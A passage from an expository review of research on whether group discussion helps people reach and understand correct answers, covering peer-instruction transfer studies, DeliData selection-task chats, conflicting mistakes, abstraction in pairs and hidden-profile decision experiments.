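In all three courses, students who had corrected their answer did much better on the new question than those who had stayed wrong, and not much worse than those who had been right all along. Suppose that some of the students who corrected their answer had understood it and did as well on the new question as those who were right from the start, while the rest had copied it and did only as well as those who stayed wrong. Then about 72% of the genetics students who corrected their answer had understood it, as had 78% and 74% of those in the two computing courses. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because students who correct a mistake may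 be more able than those who stay wrong, and so more likely to get the new question right anyway.

Porter and colleagues conclude that a higher share of such students, 85% to 89%, benefited from discussion. They divided the success rate of students who had corrected their answer by that of students who were right both times. This does not account for students who would have got the new question right anyway. The same formula gives 49% for the genetics students who were wrong both times.

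The computing results also look weaker for the class as a whole. In the architecture course, the share of right answers rose from 50% to 73% after discussion but fell to about 65% on the new question. In the theory course, it rose from 49% to 59% and then fell to about 50%, so the published percentages show almost no lasting gain. Some students had probably copied, but the paired questions may also have differed more than the instructors intended, since even students who had been right both before and after discussion often missed the new one.

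How much a student must understand to get the new question right depends on how much it differs from the original. One pair of questions in the architecture course concerned a program that takes 100 seconds on one processor core, where 90% of the work can be shared among several cores. With four cores, the program takes 90/4 + 10, or 32.5 seconds. The new question changed four cores to two. The instructor had supplied the formula, so a student could get the new question right by repeating a classmate's arithmetic with a different number. Every student who had been right twice on the original question got the new one right.

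### Did groups without a solver learn too?

Smith and colleagues concluded that discussion improves understanding even when nobody in the group knows the answer at first. Their evidence comes mainly from the difficult questions, where 16% of students were right before discussion, 32% were right after it, and 54% were right on the new question.

These class totals don't identify the groups without a solver, but they do limit how much the solvers could have contributed. Groups averaged about three students, according to Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73*. The calculation runs as follows:

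1. If solvers were spread at random, 59% of groups of three had no solver (0.84 cubed), and 41% of students were in a group with one.
2. After discussion, 32% of students were right. Solvers could have produced all of these correct answers by persuading most of their own groups.
3. On the new question, 54% were right. Even if every student who had sat with a solver got it right, the other 13 percentage points must have come from groups without one.
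4. That is a success rate of at least 22% in those groups.

But the questions had four possible answers, as Scheffer mentions in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al*, so guessing alone would give 25%. The minimum is therefore not evidence of learning. It is also unrealistically low, because not everyone who sits with a solver will understand the explanation. If three-quarters of the students in groups with a solver got the new question right, about 39% of the students in the other groups must have done so too, which is clearly better than guessing. That percentage would be even higher if able students tended to sit together, because more groups would then have lacked a solver.

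Practice could explain some of this, since students had already voted twice on the same concept. Smith and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Bruff quotes, that answering successive questions on a topic may help students learn, and their study had no comparison group that thought about the first question without discussing it. Versteeg and colleagues included such a group and found that discussion improved transfer, but its advantage in correcting errors came almost entirely from partners who already knew the answer.

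The way Smith and colleagues identified difficult questions also favours a large gain. They chose at random which question of each pair came first, so the new one had no general tendency to be easier. But they classed a pair as difficult if few students got its first question right, which is more likely when the harder question comes first. The new questions in this category were therefore probably a little easier than the originals. With only 16 pairs in total, one or two mismatched pairs could have made a visible difference.

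### Discussion compared with a teacher's explanation

Smith and colleagues followed up the study in *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (2011), with 150 students in a genetics course for biology majors and 62 in a course for other students. After the first vote, the majors did one of three things, which the researchers chose at random for each pair of questions:

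- They discussed the question and voted again, and the instructor then told them the right answer without explaining it.
- They listened to the instructor explain the answer.
- They discussed the question, voted again and then heard the explanation.

The non-majors used only the last two methods. Everyone then answered the new question alone.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved. A student who goes from 40% to 70%, for example, achieves half of it. Among the majors, discussion alone and explanation alone produced about the same improvement. In both courses, combining the two produced about twice as much improvement as explanation alone.

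With all three methods, students learned the right answer before they saw the new question, so discussion must have helped in some way other than supplying it. The researchers suggest that students who have struggled with a question get more out of the explanation that follows. If so, discussion would improve understanding even in a group that never found the answer.

But the combination also took longer. The majors spent an average of 4 minutes 42 seconds on the original question when they had both discussion and explanation, and 1 minute 54 seconds when they only listened. The researchers doubt that the extra time explains the result, because in their experience students start chatting about other things after two or three minutes. They also cite a physics experiment by Lasry and colleagues in which students spent a minute discussing a question, reflecting in silence or being distracted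 by a cartoon. Those who discussed the question improved most. But the comparison in the majors' course used only five to seven pairs of questions per method, and the researchers did not test whether the students remembered anything later.

### Transfer after the Linda puzzle

Trouche and colleagues gave their Swiss students a harder test. Besides the problem about dogs, the students got one set in a market. Michel, who sells fish, is looking at Marie, and Marie is looking at Philippe, who sells vegetables. The students had to say whether a seller is looking at a client. This time the answer cannot be determined, because if Marie is also a seller, nobody is looking at a client. Students passed only if they got both problems right, so someone who had merely learned to answer "yes" would fail.

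Of the 87 students, 19 (22%) had solved the Linda puzzle alone, and 34 (39%) passed the transfer test. Successful groups had 55 members, and 31 of them passed. Trouche and colleagues describe these 31 as most of the people who had been convinced, but the 55 include the 19 who had solved the puzzle alone. If all 19 passed, only 12 of the 36 students who had changed their minds did. If the 19 passed at the same rate as the others, about 20 of the 36 did. So probably between a third and just over half of the newly convinced students understood the answer well enough to use it again.

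The groups that stayed wrong provide a rough check on the effect of practice. Their members had also worked on the Linda puzzle twice and discussed it, but only three of the 32 passed, about as many as would be expected from random guessing. They may have been weaker reasoners than the others, since failure wasn't randomly assigned. Even so, going over the puzzle again seems to have done little for people who never reached the right answer.

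### Children taught by other children

In the experiment with ten-year-olds, each class discussed two of the arithmetic problems in groups, and the experimenter explained the third. The children then solved a new version of each problem alone. The textbook problem, for example, was about a girl whose favourite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right. She has 76 books, one fewer than 33 + 44, because adding the two numbers counts the favourite twice. The new version was about a house that is 62nd from one end of a street and 34th from the other.

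| Problem | Passed after the experimenter's explanation | Passed after discussion in a group where someone had the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Widget | 57% | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Textbook | 55% | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| Stamp | 57% | 28 of 63 (44%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Trouche and colleagues conclude that children learned about as well from each other as from an adult.

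The comparison slightly favours the groups, because more of their members knew the answer at the start. On the widget problem, at least seven of the 30 knew it. If all seven passed, 12 of the other 23 did (52%), which is still close to the result for the experimenter's explanation. On the stamp problem, which solvers found harder to explain, the groups may really have done worse.

However, a teacher could not rely on discussion alone, because many groups never had the right answer. Only 23% of all the children who discussed the widget problem passed. Across the three problems, children in groups where nobody had the right answer before or after talking passed in only eight of nearly 120 cases. If discussion often improved children's understanding without leading them to the answer, more of them should have passed. By contrast, 44% of the genetics students got the new question right after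 being wrong twice. The difference may be partly due to the format, since the children had to work out a number while the genetics students could choose from a list.

### Taking a method away from the group

On some tasks, every new problem has a different answer, so people can't copy the answer from an earlier one. In *Group-to-Individual Problem-Solving Transfer*, Laughlin, Carey and Kerr (2008) had sets of three people solve four letters-to-numbers codes. Some worked as a group on all four and some worked alone on all four. The rest started as a group and switched to working alone after one, two or three codes.

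Solving one code as a group was enough to make people better at solving later ones alone. On the second and third codes, people who had switched to working alone did as well as the groups that stayed together. On the fourth they fell short, because those groups did exceptionally well. People who worked alone throughout had just as many codes to practise on, so practice cannot explain the advantage. People presumably learned a method in the group, such as adding up many letters at once. They may have learned it from the most skilled member, or the group may have worked it out together.

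The evidence of transfer is weaker for problems about bias in decision-making. In *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* (Curşeu, Meslec and colleagues, 2015), 148 Dutch students worked on ten such problems alone, then the same ten in groups, then ten new ones alone. Their average individual score rose from 3.89 on the first set to 4.47 on the second. No students did both sets without a discussion in between, so practice or an easier second set could explain the increase.

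Members of groups that had outscored their own members gained the most, which Curşeu and colleagues attribute to better collective thinking. But luck could produce the same pattern. If a group's members happen to score badly on the first ten problems, the group will look good by comparison, and its members will tend to improve on the next ten. The individual scores were unreliable enough to make this a serious concern.

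Most of these tests took place within minutes of the discussion. The main exception is a set of market experiments with the selection task and a probability puzzle, in which the benefit of having traded in a team lasted up to five weeks. Traders also received feedback on their earnings, so the result may not hold for discussion alone.

Even a delayed test cannot show where an idea came from, because a student who understands a classmate's explanation and one who works out the same reasoning during the discussion will both solve the new problem. The most useful figure would be the pass rate among members of groups that found the answer when no member had it beforehand. Trouche and colleagues had three such groups for the Linda puzzle and nine for the children's problems, but they did not report those members' transfer results separately. A high pass rate would show that the new answers were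 more than lucky guesses, but not whether one member had worked out the answer and taught it to the rest.

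## What happens in the conversation when nobody starts out right?

If every member of a group starts with a wrong answer, the group can reach the right one only if members combine parts of their answers or someone thinks of something new. In conversation, two people who have made different mistakes may notice each other's, or one may have the part of the answer that the other lacks. Someone who has to justify a choice may find that their reason is bad. People who picture a problem differently may have to describe it more abstractly to discuss it, which may make the solution easier to see.

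Transcripts can show these things happening. To find out whether they make a new correct answer more likely, researchers need experiments that change who talks to whom, or what they talk about.

### How one group found the A and the 7

Karadzhov and colleagues print one DeliData chat in full as an example of a constructive conversation. The cards were A, S, 6 and 7, so the correct answer was the A and the 7. The three members, who had animal nicknames, told each other that they had started with these answers:

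| Member | Initial answer | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 6 and S | The decision on every card |
| Alpaca | A | Left out the 7 |
| Tiger | A, 6 and 7 | Included the 6 |

Tiger explained first, saying the 7 might have a consonant on the back. That was a bad reason, since a consonant there would not matter. Moments later Tiger corrected it, saying the group should look for a vowel behind the 7 because a vowel would break the rule.

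Tiger then asked why anyone would turn the S. Leopard replied that the S might have an even number on the back and the 6 might have a vowel. Alpaca objected that the rule is about what is behind vowels, not what is behind even numbers. This rules out turning the 6, and also the S, because an even number behind a consonant would matter only if the rule worked in both directions. Leopard, who had been wrong about every card, was then the first to name the A and the 7 as the answer. Tiger dropped the 6, Alpaca added the 7, and all three agreed.

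Much of this was pooling choices that members had already made. Tiger had included the 7 from the start and Alpaca had left out the 6, so between them they already had the right decision on every card. But Alpaca had left out the 6 only because of a mistaken belief that people could choose just one card. The argument against the 6 came after Leopard had tried to defend choosing that card, so the group probably worked out at least one of the reasons during the chat.

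Asking for a reason does not always have this effect. In a chat that Karadzhov and colleagues present as a failure, one member asked why the group should turn the A. Another gave a good reason, then added that the other cards were not worth turning because they were odd numbers or consonants. The group did need to turn the odd number, and a third member had at first wanted to turn all four cards. But nobody objected, and the group settled on the A alone.

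### Do successful groups ask more questions?

Karadzhov and colleagues labelled all 14,003 messages in the collection. They called a message "probing" if it invited discussion without adding information, for example by asking what someone had chosen or why. They called it "reasoning" if it gave an argument or asked for one, so a message could be both. They then compared the groups that found the answer without a solver with the groups that had a solver from the start:

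| Type of message | Succeeded without a solver | Had a solver at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Reasoning | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| About which cards to choose | 30.4% | 35.7% |

Karadzhov and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups without a solver reached the answer by actively deliberating. However, the differences are small, and the researchers do not report a significance test. A typical chat contained about 21 messages about the puzzle, so the groups that discovered the answer wrote less than one extra probing message and slightly more than one extra reasoning message.

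The comparison also mixes up two things, because a group with a solver may have less need to ask questions. It would be more useful to compare groups that started without a solver and succeeded with groups that started without one and failed. The published totals allow a rough estimate for the failures:

1. The percentages appear to leave out greetings and other messages unrelated to the puzzle. On that basis, 16.2% of the messages in the whole collection were probing and 40.8% were reasoning.
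2. By the earlier estimates, about 155 to 165 groups had a solver, and about 105 to 130 succeeded without one. That leaves between 205 and 240 groups that had no solver and failed.
3. For the overall averages to come out right, about 17% of the messages in these failed groups must have been probing and about 41% reasoning.

The groups that failed therefore seem to have asked about as many questions as those that succeeded, and to have reasoned almost as much. Most of the difference that Karadzhov and colleagues found probably comes from the absence of a solver rather than from anything that helped groups find the answer. This estimate assumes that the three kinds of group wrote roughly the same number of messages.

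Label counts can also hide important disagreements, because a message that disagreed and gave a reason was counted as reasoning. Alpaca's objection to the 6 is therefore not among the 111 messages labeled "disagree". That low count, compared with 2,048 for "agree", makes the chats look very harmonious.

A question also depends on what came before it. In *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?*, Nath, Venkatesha and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify the earlier messages that led to each probing question in DeliData, and asked people to check a sample. The model found an average of about two such messages for each question. In one chain, a member claimed that the group had to choose at least the A or the 4, which led to a request to explain why. A request like that can expose a mistake only if somebody has already said something specific enough to be wrong. These links show what prompted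 a question, but they don't show whether it helped.

### When two mistakes conflict

The idea that two wrong answers can lead to a right one comes partly from research on children. Young children often think that pouring water into a different glass changes how much there is. One child may notice only the water's height and say that a tall, narrow glass holds more, while another notices only its width and says that a short, wide one does.

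In 1982, Ames and Murray tested the effect of disagreement by pairing children who gave opposite wrong answers about conservation, the principle that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. Some of the children went on to give correct answers. *Identity and influence in children's social interactions* cites this study, among others, as evidence that interaction helps children understand conservation. The same year, Glachan and Light concluded from work with puzzles that two children with poor strategies can reach a better one together.

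The children may not need to take part in the disagreement. For *Conservation through conflict* (1991), 136 children aged five to eight heard stories about conservation problems. Half of the stories had two characters with conflicting wrong views, and the other half had no conflict. The study concluded that hearing about a conflict can affect children's reasoning, and that this supports the controversial claim that a clash between two wrong answers is enough. If so, part of the benefit of discussion may come from learning that another answer is possible, which does not require a conversation.

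Decimal fractions show more exactly how two mistakes can expose each other. Suppose one pupil thinks that the longer decimal is always larger, and another thinks that the shorter one is:

| Comparison | "Longer is larger" | "Shorter is larger" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

The two pupils disagree both times, and each is right once. If they can check the answers, they will find that neither rule always works. Two pupils who both believe that longer is larger will agree both times and have no reason to check.

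In *Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!*, Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner (2000) studied low-achieving 15- and 16-year-olds who had trouble comparing decimals. They first used a questionnaire to diagnose each pupil's mistake. The pupils then worked in pairs on a six-card task designed to bring different mistakes into conflict. Two days later, they answered a similar questionnaire alone.

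In each of the seven pairs whose members had made different mistakes, at least one pupil now used a correct method. No one changed in the pairs whose members had made the same mistake, although there were only three or four of these (the published summary gives both numbers). Schwarz and his colleagues then observed one pair closely and repeated the experiment with 72 pupils. They report that the repeat confirmed the effect, and conclude that two wrong pupils can correct each other if they disagree, have different strategies and can test their ideas.

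The last of these conditions limits what we can learn from the study about groups that only talk. The observed pair had a calculator, which they could use to check which number was larger. A group working on the selection task has no such check. Pupils whose partners made the same mistake did not improve, which suggests that feedback alone was not enough, but the comparison involves very few pairs. Some mistakes may also have been easier to correct than others and more common in the mixed pairs.

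In four other pairs, one pupil already had a correct method, but only one of the four partners learned it. This is surprising because in other studies a partner who knows more usually helps. In *Social interaction and conceptual change pave the way away from children’s misconceptions*, for example, seven- and eight-year-olds learned about the shape of the earth from better-informed classmates, mostly by adopting their answers. With only four pairs, the poor result for decimals may be due to chance.

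The trial with medical students by Versteeg and colleagues gives less support to the idea that conflicting mistakes help. Pairs that began with two different wrong answers were only slightly more likely to produce a correct one than pairs that began with the same wrong answer. But two students can choose different options for the same bad reason, and the students got no feedback during the discussion on whether they were right.

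Disagreement between children may not be the most helpful kind of conflict for learning, either. Druyan (2001), in *A comparison of four types of cognitive conflict*, gave 395 children problems about balancing weights and confronted them with evidence they could see, evidence they could feel, another child's view or an adult's view. Feeling the weights was best at getting preschoolers to consider distance, and conflict with an adult was best at getting children to coordinate what they had learned. Schwarz himself was still cautious about the wider claim that arguing improves understanding. Asterhan and Schwarz (2007) wrote that nobody had yet succeeded in testing its benefits with a rigorous experiment.

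### Finding a more abstract description

A conversation may also change how people describe a problem. If the first gear in a row turns clockwise, for example, which way does the last one turn? You can imagine each gear turning the next, perhaps following them with your hands. Or you can notice that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, so every odd-numbered gear turns the same way as the first. This rule lets you solve a row of 131 gears as easily as a row of five.

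Schwartz gave school pupils problems of this kind in 1995. Pairs found the odd-and-even rule about four times as often as pupils working alone. The second pupil's own chance of finding the rule cannot explain this difference, because two pupils working separately are less than twice as likely as one to find it. On other problems, pairs also produced abstract diagrams more often than would be expected from two pupils working separately.

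Schwartz suggested that the partners needed a description they could share. One pupil may follow the gears with a finger while the other pictures them from a different side, so saying "this one goes that way" soon becomes confusing. Numbering the gears helps the partners understand each other and makes the pattern easier to notice. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, draw on this idea to suggest that building a common representation can reveal gaps in students' knowledge. Roschelle (1992), in *Learning by collaborating*, also saw the main problem as how two people come to share a meaning, but examined a single case of conceptual change in conversation, which can show how this happens but not how often.

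This is some of the best evidence that pairs can produce something neither partner would have produced alone. It does not show exactly what the conversation contributed, because a partner also brings company, motivation and practical help. A later experiment with the gears, *Interaction, cognitive diversity and abstraction*, again found that pairs did better than individuals, but people who began alone and joined a partner halfway through did best. The researchers had expected that partners who talk from the start might come to think too alike before forming their own ideas.

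In *Abstraction and Cognitive Flexibility in Collective Problem Solving*, Fjaellingsdal, Vesper and colleagues (2020) tested the value of different ideas by giving people different experiences. They asked 225 participants to classify cartoon aliens as friendly or dangerous, and told them after each choice whether they were right. Everyone first worked alone for 14 minutes. A participant might learn that an alien was dangerous if it had its arms up and also had either spots or slim legs. Some people then continued alone, while others joined a partner who had learned either the same rule or a different one.

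The rule changed repeatedly during the next 21 minutes, but always had the same form: one feature had to be present, together with at least one of two others. Anyone who noticed this could learn each new rule faster. Pairs with different training did better than pairs with the same training, which in turn did better than individuals. The researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so this is much stronger evidence that variety helps than a correlation would be.

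The effect of different training was small, though. It multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 1.14, which would raise a success rate of 75% to about 77%. Partners with different training had also seen two examples of the general form between them, while partners with the same training had seen only one. One person who had learned both rules might have done just as well. The researchers had also predicted that mixed pairs would be less likely to keep using an old rule after it changed, but the difference from the other pairs was not significant.

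Tylén, Fusaroli and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Route to Abstraction*, also report that interaction and diversity helped people in a classification task, including when they had to apply what they had learned to new cases. In physics, Ploetzner and Kneser (1998), in *Steps Towards the Acquisition of Expertise*, taught each partner a different half of the material, then gave the pair problems that required both halves. This guarantees that a correct answer will be new to both partners, but also that each has part of what the pair needs.

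People can sometimes notice a hidden pattern together without talking. In *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task*, participants saw only what their partner had chosen in the previous round, not the partner's reward or reasons. They still understood the rule behind the task better than people without a partner. The researchers could not tell which part of the interaction had helped.

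### New ideas or better answers to copy?

In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) studied naturally occurring variety by counting the different initial answers in each DeliData group. Groups with more variety improved more, whether or not they included a solver. Larger groups also improved more, but apparently only because they tended to contain more different answers. Adding group size to a prediction based on variety did not make it significantly better (p = 0.81), but adding variety to a prediction based on size did (p = 0.0006).

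The link between variety and improvement fits the idea that people who make different mistakes expose each other's errors, but it also fits simple copying. Karadzhov and colleagues measured improvement on DeliData's partial-credit scale, on which members can improve by copying a better but still wrong answer. Members can only do this if their answers differ, so variety would predict improvement even if no group ever had a new idea. A better test would be whether, among groups where nobody started out right, the more varied ones were more likely to reach exactly the right pair of cards.

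Groups that mentioned more combinations of cards during the chat also improved more. The correlation was 0.28, so the number of combinations accounts for about 8% of the variation in improvement. Part of this correlation may be circular, because a group that discovers the right answer will usually mention it, which adds one to the count. Karadzhov and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows only associations, and that success may lead to more varied discussion as well as result from it.

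Their results do suggest that some kinds of question broaden a discussion more than others. Groups that asked for reasons more often also mentioned more combinations (a correlation of 0.41). The link was weaker for questions about particular cards (0.26) and absent for messages that only managed the conversation. Again, the influence could run in either direction, since a group with several proposals has more to ask about.

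When a question has only two possible answers, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi asked 24 groups of students whether eight arguments were valid. The groups gave 150 correct verdicts out of 192, and each time at least one member had been right beforehand. This doesn't prove that discussion only spreads existing answers, because the groups had almost no opportunity to produce a correct answer that no member had. The truth-wins rule, which predicts a correct verdict only when at least one member starts out right, fitted 151 of the verdicts (78.64%). Since 150 of these were the correct verdicts, it seems that a whole group started out wrong only once.

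*DeliChess* helps show whether the DeliData findings hold for a harder task. In 107 groups averaging 3.4 people, players chose among five possible moves in each of three chess puzzles. The researchers gave the best move a score of 1 and took off 0.2 for each place below it. After discussion, scores rose by an average of 0.07, or about a third of a place. Groups whose members' initial scores differed more tended to improve slightly more on one of the three scoring methods, as the DeliData results would suggest. But here too, the weaker players may just have copied the stronger ones.

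Groups that asked more probing questions did not improve significantly more overall. The results varied with the type of question and puzzle:

- Groups that asked more about particular moves improved more (a correlation of 0.24).
- The link was weaker for groups that asked for more reasons, and not statistically significant (0.17).
- In endgame puzzles, which have few pieces left on the board, groups that asked more questions improved less.

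The endgame result doesn't necessarily mean that questions did harm, because confused groups may ask more of them. The researchers also identified the questions with software trained on DeliData, and it made mistakes. In an excerpt they print, it did not label "Which can easily be eliminated?" as probing. Such errors could hide a real connection between questions and improvement. With so many comparisons, some of the significant results may also be due to chance.

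An experiment can avoid the problem of confused groups asking more questions by adding questions to only some discussions. For a 2024 doctoral thesis, Karadzhov developed DeliBot, a chatbot that joins a group and asks probing questions without proposing answers. *DeliChess* reports that DeliBot significantly improved group performance. It also describes a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which similar chatbots made groups more engaged and their reasoning more varied when they tried to identify text written by AI. *DeliChess* gives no figures for either result. DeliBot could raise the average score by encouraging solvers to explain their answers, so its effect on groups without a solver would be more informative.

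## Can a group assemble an answer from facts held by different members?

In the selection task, everyone sees the same four cards, so one person can work out the answer and prove it. But members of a committee often know different things. Psychologists study this situation with the hidden profile, a decision task in which the experimenter distributes the facts so that no member can justify the best option alone. A group that does justify it must have combined facts held by different members.

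The following example is much like the one Stasser and Titus (1985) use to explain the idea in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Ana, Ben and Cleo have to hire either Grant or Hill. Of eleven equally important facts, seven favour Grant (G1 to G7) and four favour Hill (H1 to H4).

| Who knows the facts | Facts favouring Grant | Facts favouring Hill | Better candidate on these facts |
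|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | G1, G2, G3 | H1, H2, H3, H4 | Hill, 4 to 3 |
| Ben | G1, G4, G5 | H1, H2, H3, H4 | Hill, 4 to 3 |
| Cleo | G1, G6, G7 | H1, H2, H3, H4 | Hill, 4 to 3 |
| All three together | G1 to G7 | H1, H2, H3, H4 | Grant, 7 to 4 |

The members would vote unanimously for the worse candidate. Giving more weight to confident members would not help, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows with a similar example about a crime suspect. To choose the better candidate, the members have to exchange facts as well as opinions.

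They don't have to exchange all of these facts, though. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each mention one fact that only they know, everyone will know five facts in Grant's favour and four in Hill's. But each would have to make a point in favour of a candidate they currently oppose.

### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus tested this with 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight strengths and four weaknesses, and each rival had four of each. In some groups, every member read all of this information. In the hidden-profile groups, each member read all four of the best candidate's weaknesses but only two of the strengths. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information, and collected the descriptions before the discussion.

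In one version of the hidden profile, all four members had facts that favoured the same rival. In the other, two members had facts that favoured one rival, and two had facts that favoured the other.

| Facts given to members | Members favouring the best candidate before discussion | Members favouring the best candidate afterwards | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 85% | 15 of 18 (83%) |
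| Hidden profile, same rival favoured | 25% | 20% | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Hidden profile, different rivals favoured | 21% | 17% | 2 of 17 (12%) |

Discussion made members of the hidden-profile groups slightly less likely to favour the best candidate, although between them they had all the facts they needed. Seven of these groups chose the best candidate, but they may not have done so by pooling their facts. In each of the seven, at least two of the four members had favoured that candidate from the start. About nine groups should have had that many initial supporters by chance, so the groups could have done this well just by following their members' initial preferences.

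One objection is that "best" depended on how other students had rated the candidates' qualities. A third of the students who read everything preferred someone else, so some groups may have chosen another candidate because of their tastes rather than because they lacked information. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, dealt with this by assigning a rating to each characteristic and paying people for choosing the best candidate. Groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

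The failure is also common across studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod's (2012) meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Such ratios often compare odds rather than percentages. If 80% of fully informed groups succeed, about 33% of hidden-profile groups would succeed if this ratio compares odds, or 10% if it compares percentages.

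### Why members don't use the facts they have

Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each member of a three-person group independently has a 40% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to one member has a 40% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6^3).

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) recorded groups of three students choosing a pilot for an airline. The groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts, which all three members knew, and 55% of the unshared ones, which only one member knew. Any of the three could mention a shared fact, so if each member had been as likely to mention a shared fact as an unshared one, and members had spoken up independently, the groups would have mentioned about 91% of the shared facts. The actual figure was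 lower, so members don't seem to have been holding back what only they knew.

The groups also repeated shared facts more often. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to a failure to correct for this repetition. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all mention H1, the group hears three comments in Hill's favour, all based on the same fact.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups mostly discussed facts that all three members knew beforehand, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that just one member knew.

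Another difficulty is that members tend to argue for the preference they arrive with. Stasser and Titus suggest that people find supporting facts easier to remember and feel that others expect them to defend their choice. After the discussions, members of their hidden-profile groups remembered more of the winning candidate's strengths than before, although most of them had already read about those strengths. If everyone favours the same candidate, members may see little left to discuss. One of the groups choosing a pilot compared preferences, found that they agreed and stopped without mentioning any facts.

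People may miss the best option even after learning all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people their own set of facts, then a written discussion in which the group members shared all their facts. They still hardly ever found the best option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues explain that people accept facts that support their preference at face value but examine contradictory ones more critically. People also tend to consider a fact more credible if others know it too.

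By contrast, Trouche and colleagues found that a printed argument often corrected people's answers to the Linda puzzle. The argument proves that the popular answer is wrong, while a new fact about a job candidate only adds evidence for or against that candidate, and a reader can always decide that it isn't very important.

Members' beliefs about the task also affect what they discuss. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), groups tried to identify the guilty suspect in a crime. When important clues were unshared, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case named the right suspect, compared with 35% of those that believed they did not. The groups that believed they had enough evidence also focused more on the important clues. Both sets of groups had the same clues, so the usual failure seems to come partly from treating the discussion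 as a matter of opinion.

Researchers still use crime puzzles of this kind. In *Group identification drives brain integration for collective performance* (2025), each member receives 18 common clues about three suspects and two private ones. The common clues point to two of the suspects, but the full set of 24 clues rules both out. Members have a separate stage for sharing private information before the discussion, so a group is less likely to overlook a clue because nobody brings it up.

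### Disagreement among people who are all wrong

In DeliData, groups with more varied initial answers improved more, but their members may just have copied better answers from each other. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by forming groups in which members disagreed but none favoured the right candidate.

The students chose among four pilots. The best had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the other three each had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each member learned only three of the best pilot's strengths and all three weaknesses, while for each of the other pilots they learned all four strengths and only two weaknesses. In a preliminary test, 87% of students with all the facts chose the best pilot, compared with 11% of students who had only one member's share.

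The students first studied their facts and chose a pilot alone. The researchers then used these choices to put together different kinds of group, and told them that the full information clearly favoured one candidate. The results for the 135 groups were as follows:

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |
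| All favoured the same wrong pilot | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Two favoured one wrong pilot, one favoured another | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| Each favoured a different wrong pilot | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Two favoured the same wrong pilot, one favoured the best | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Two favoured different wrong pilots, one favoured the best | 22 | 13 (59%) |

(The paper's chart gives 28% for the third row, but its counts imply 27%.)

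Of the 74 hidden-profile groups in which nobody favoured the best pilot before discussion, 14 reached the correct answer. Members had initially disagreed in 12 of those 14 groups. It made no difference whether there were two opinions or three.

The evidence that disagreement helps is only suggestive. The researchers report a probability of 0.044 that chance alone would produce a difference this large between groups that disagreed (12 of 46) and groups that agreed (2 of 28). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 0.065. The researchers also could not assign people to groups entirely at random because they had to match preferences.

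The 26% success rate is also close to the 25% that groups would achieve by picking one of the four pilots at random. But groups rarely choose at random. In the experiment by Stasser and Titus, only one of the 40 groups that could have chosen a candidate no member favoured did so. Groups that disagreed about the pilots may have chosen the best one partly by elimination, after members pointed out the weaknesses of each other's favourites.

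The recordings suggest a simpler process, in which disagreement helped by bringing out more facts. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of all the facts instead of 54%. Even when nobody favoured the best pilot, groups that disagreed mentioned more of the facts about that pilot (58% against 46%). Once the researchers accounted for this difference, disagreement no longer predicted success. The link between discussing the best pilot and choosing that pilot could also run the other way, since a group that is starting to favour a candidate will say more about that candidate.

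Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but their groups did no better when different members' facts favoured different rivals. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the students' actual preferences often differed from the ones the facts were supposed to produce. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences, so the earlier experiment was a poor test of whether disagreement helps.

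Among groups that disagreed, having one member who supported the best pilot more than doubled the success rate, from 26% to 62%. This is surprising because the facts these supporters had received made the best pilot look slightly worse than the others. They had probably given some facts unusual weight or made a lucky choice. *Process gains in group decision making* measures a group's potential by the average quality of its members' decisions before discussion. By that standard, groups with one supporter out of three should have succeeded 33% of the time.

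Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that a group can produce the proof during its discussion. No member can show at the start that one pilot is best, but once members have shared enough facts, anyone can count them. Supporters also made sure that the group discussed their candidate, and groups with a supporter mentioned 77% of the facts about the best pilot.

### Rebuilding a half-heard announcement

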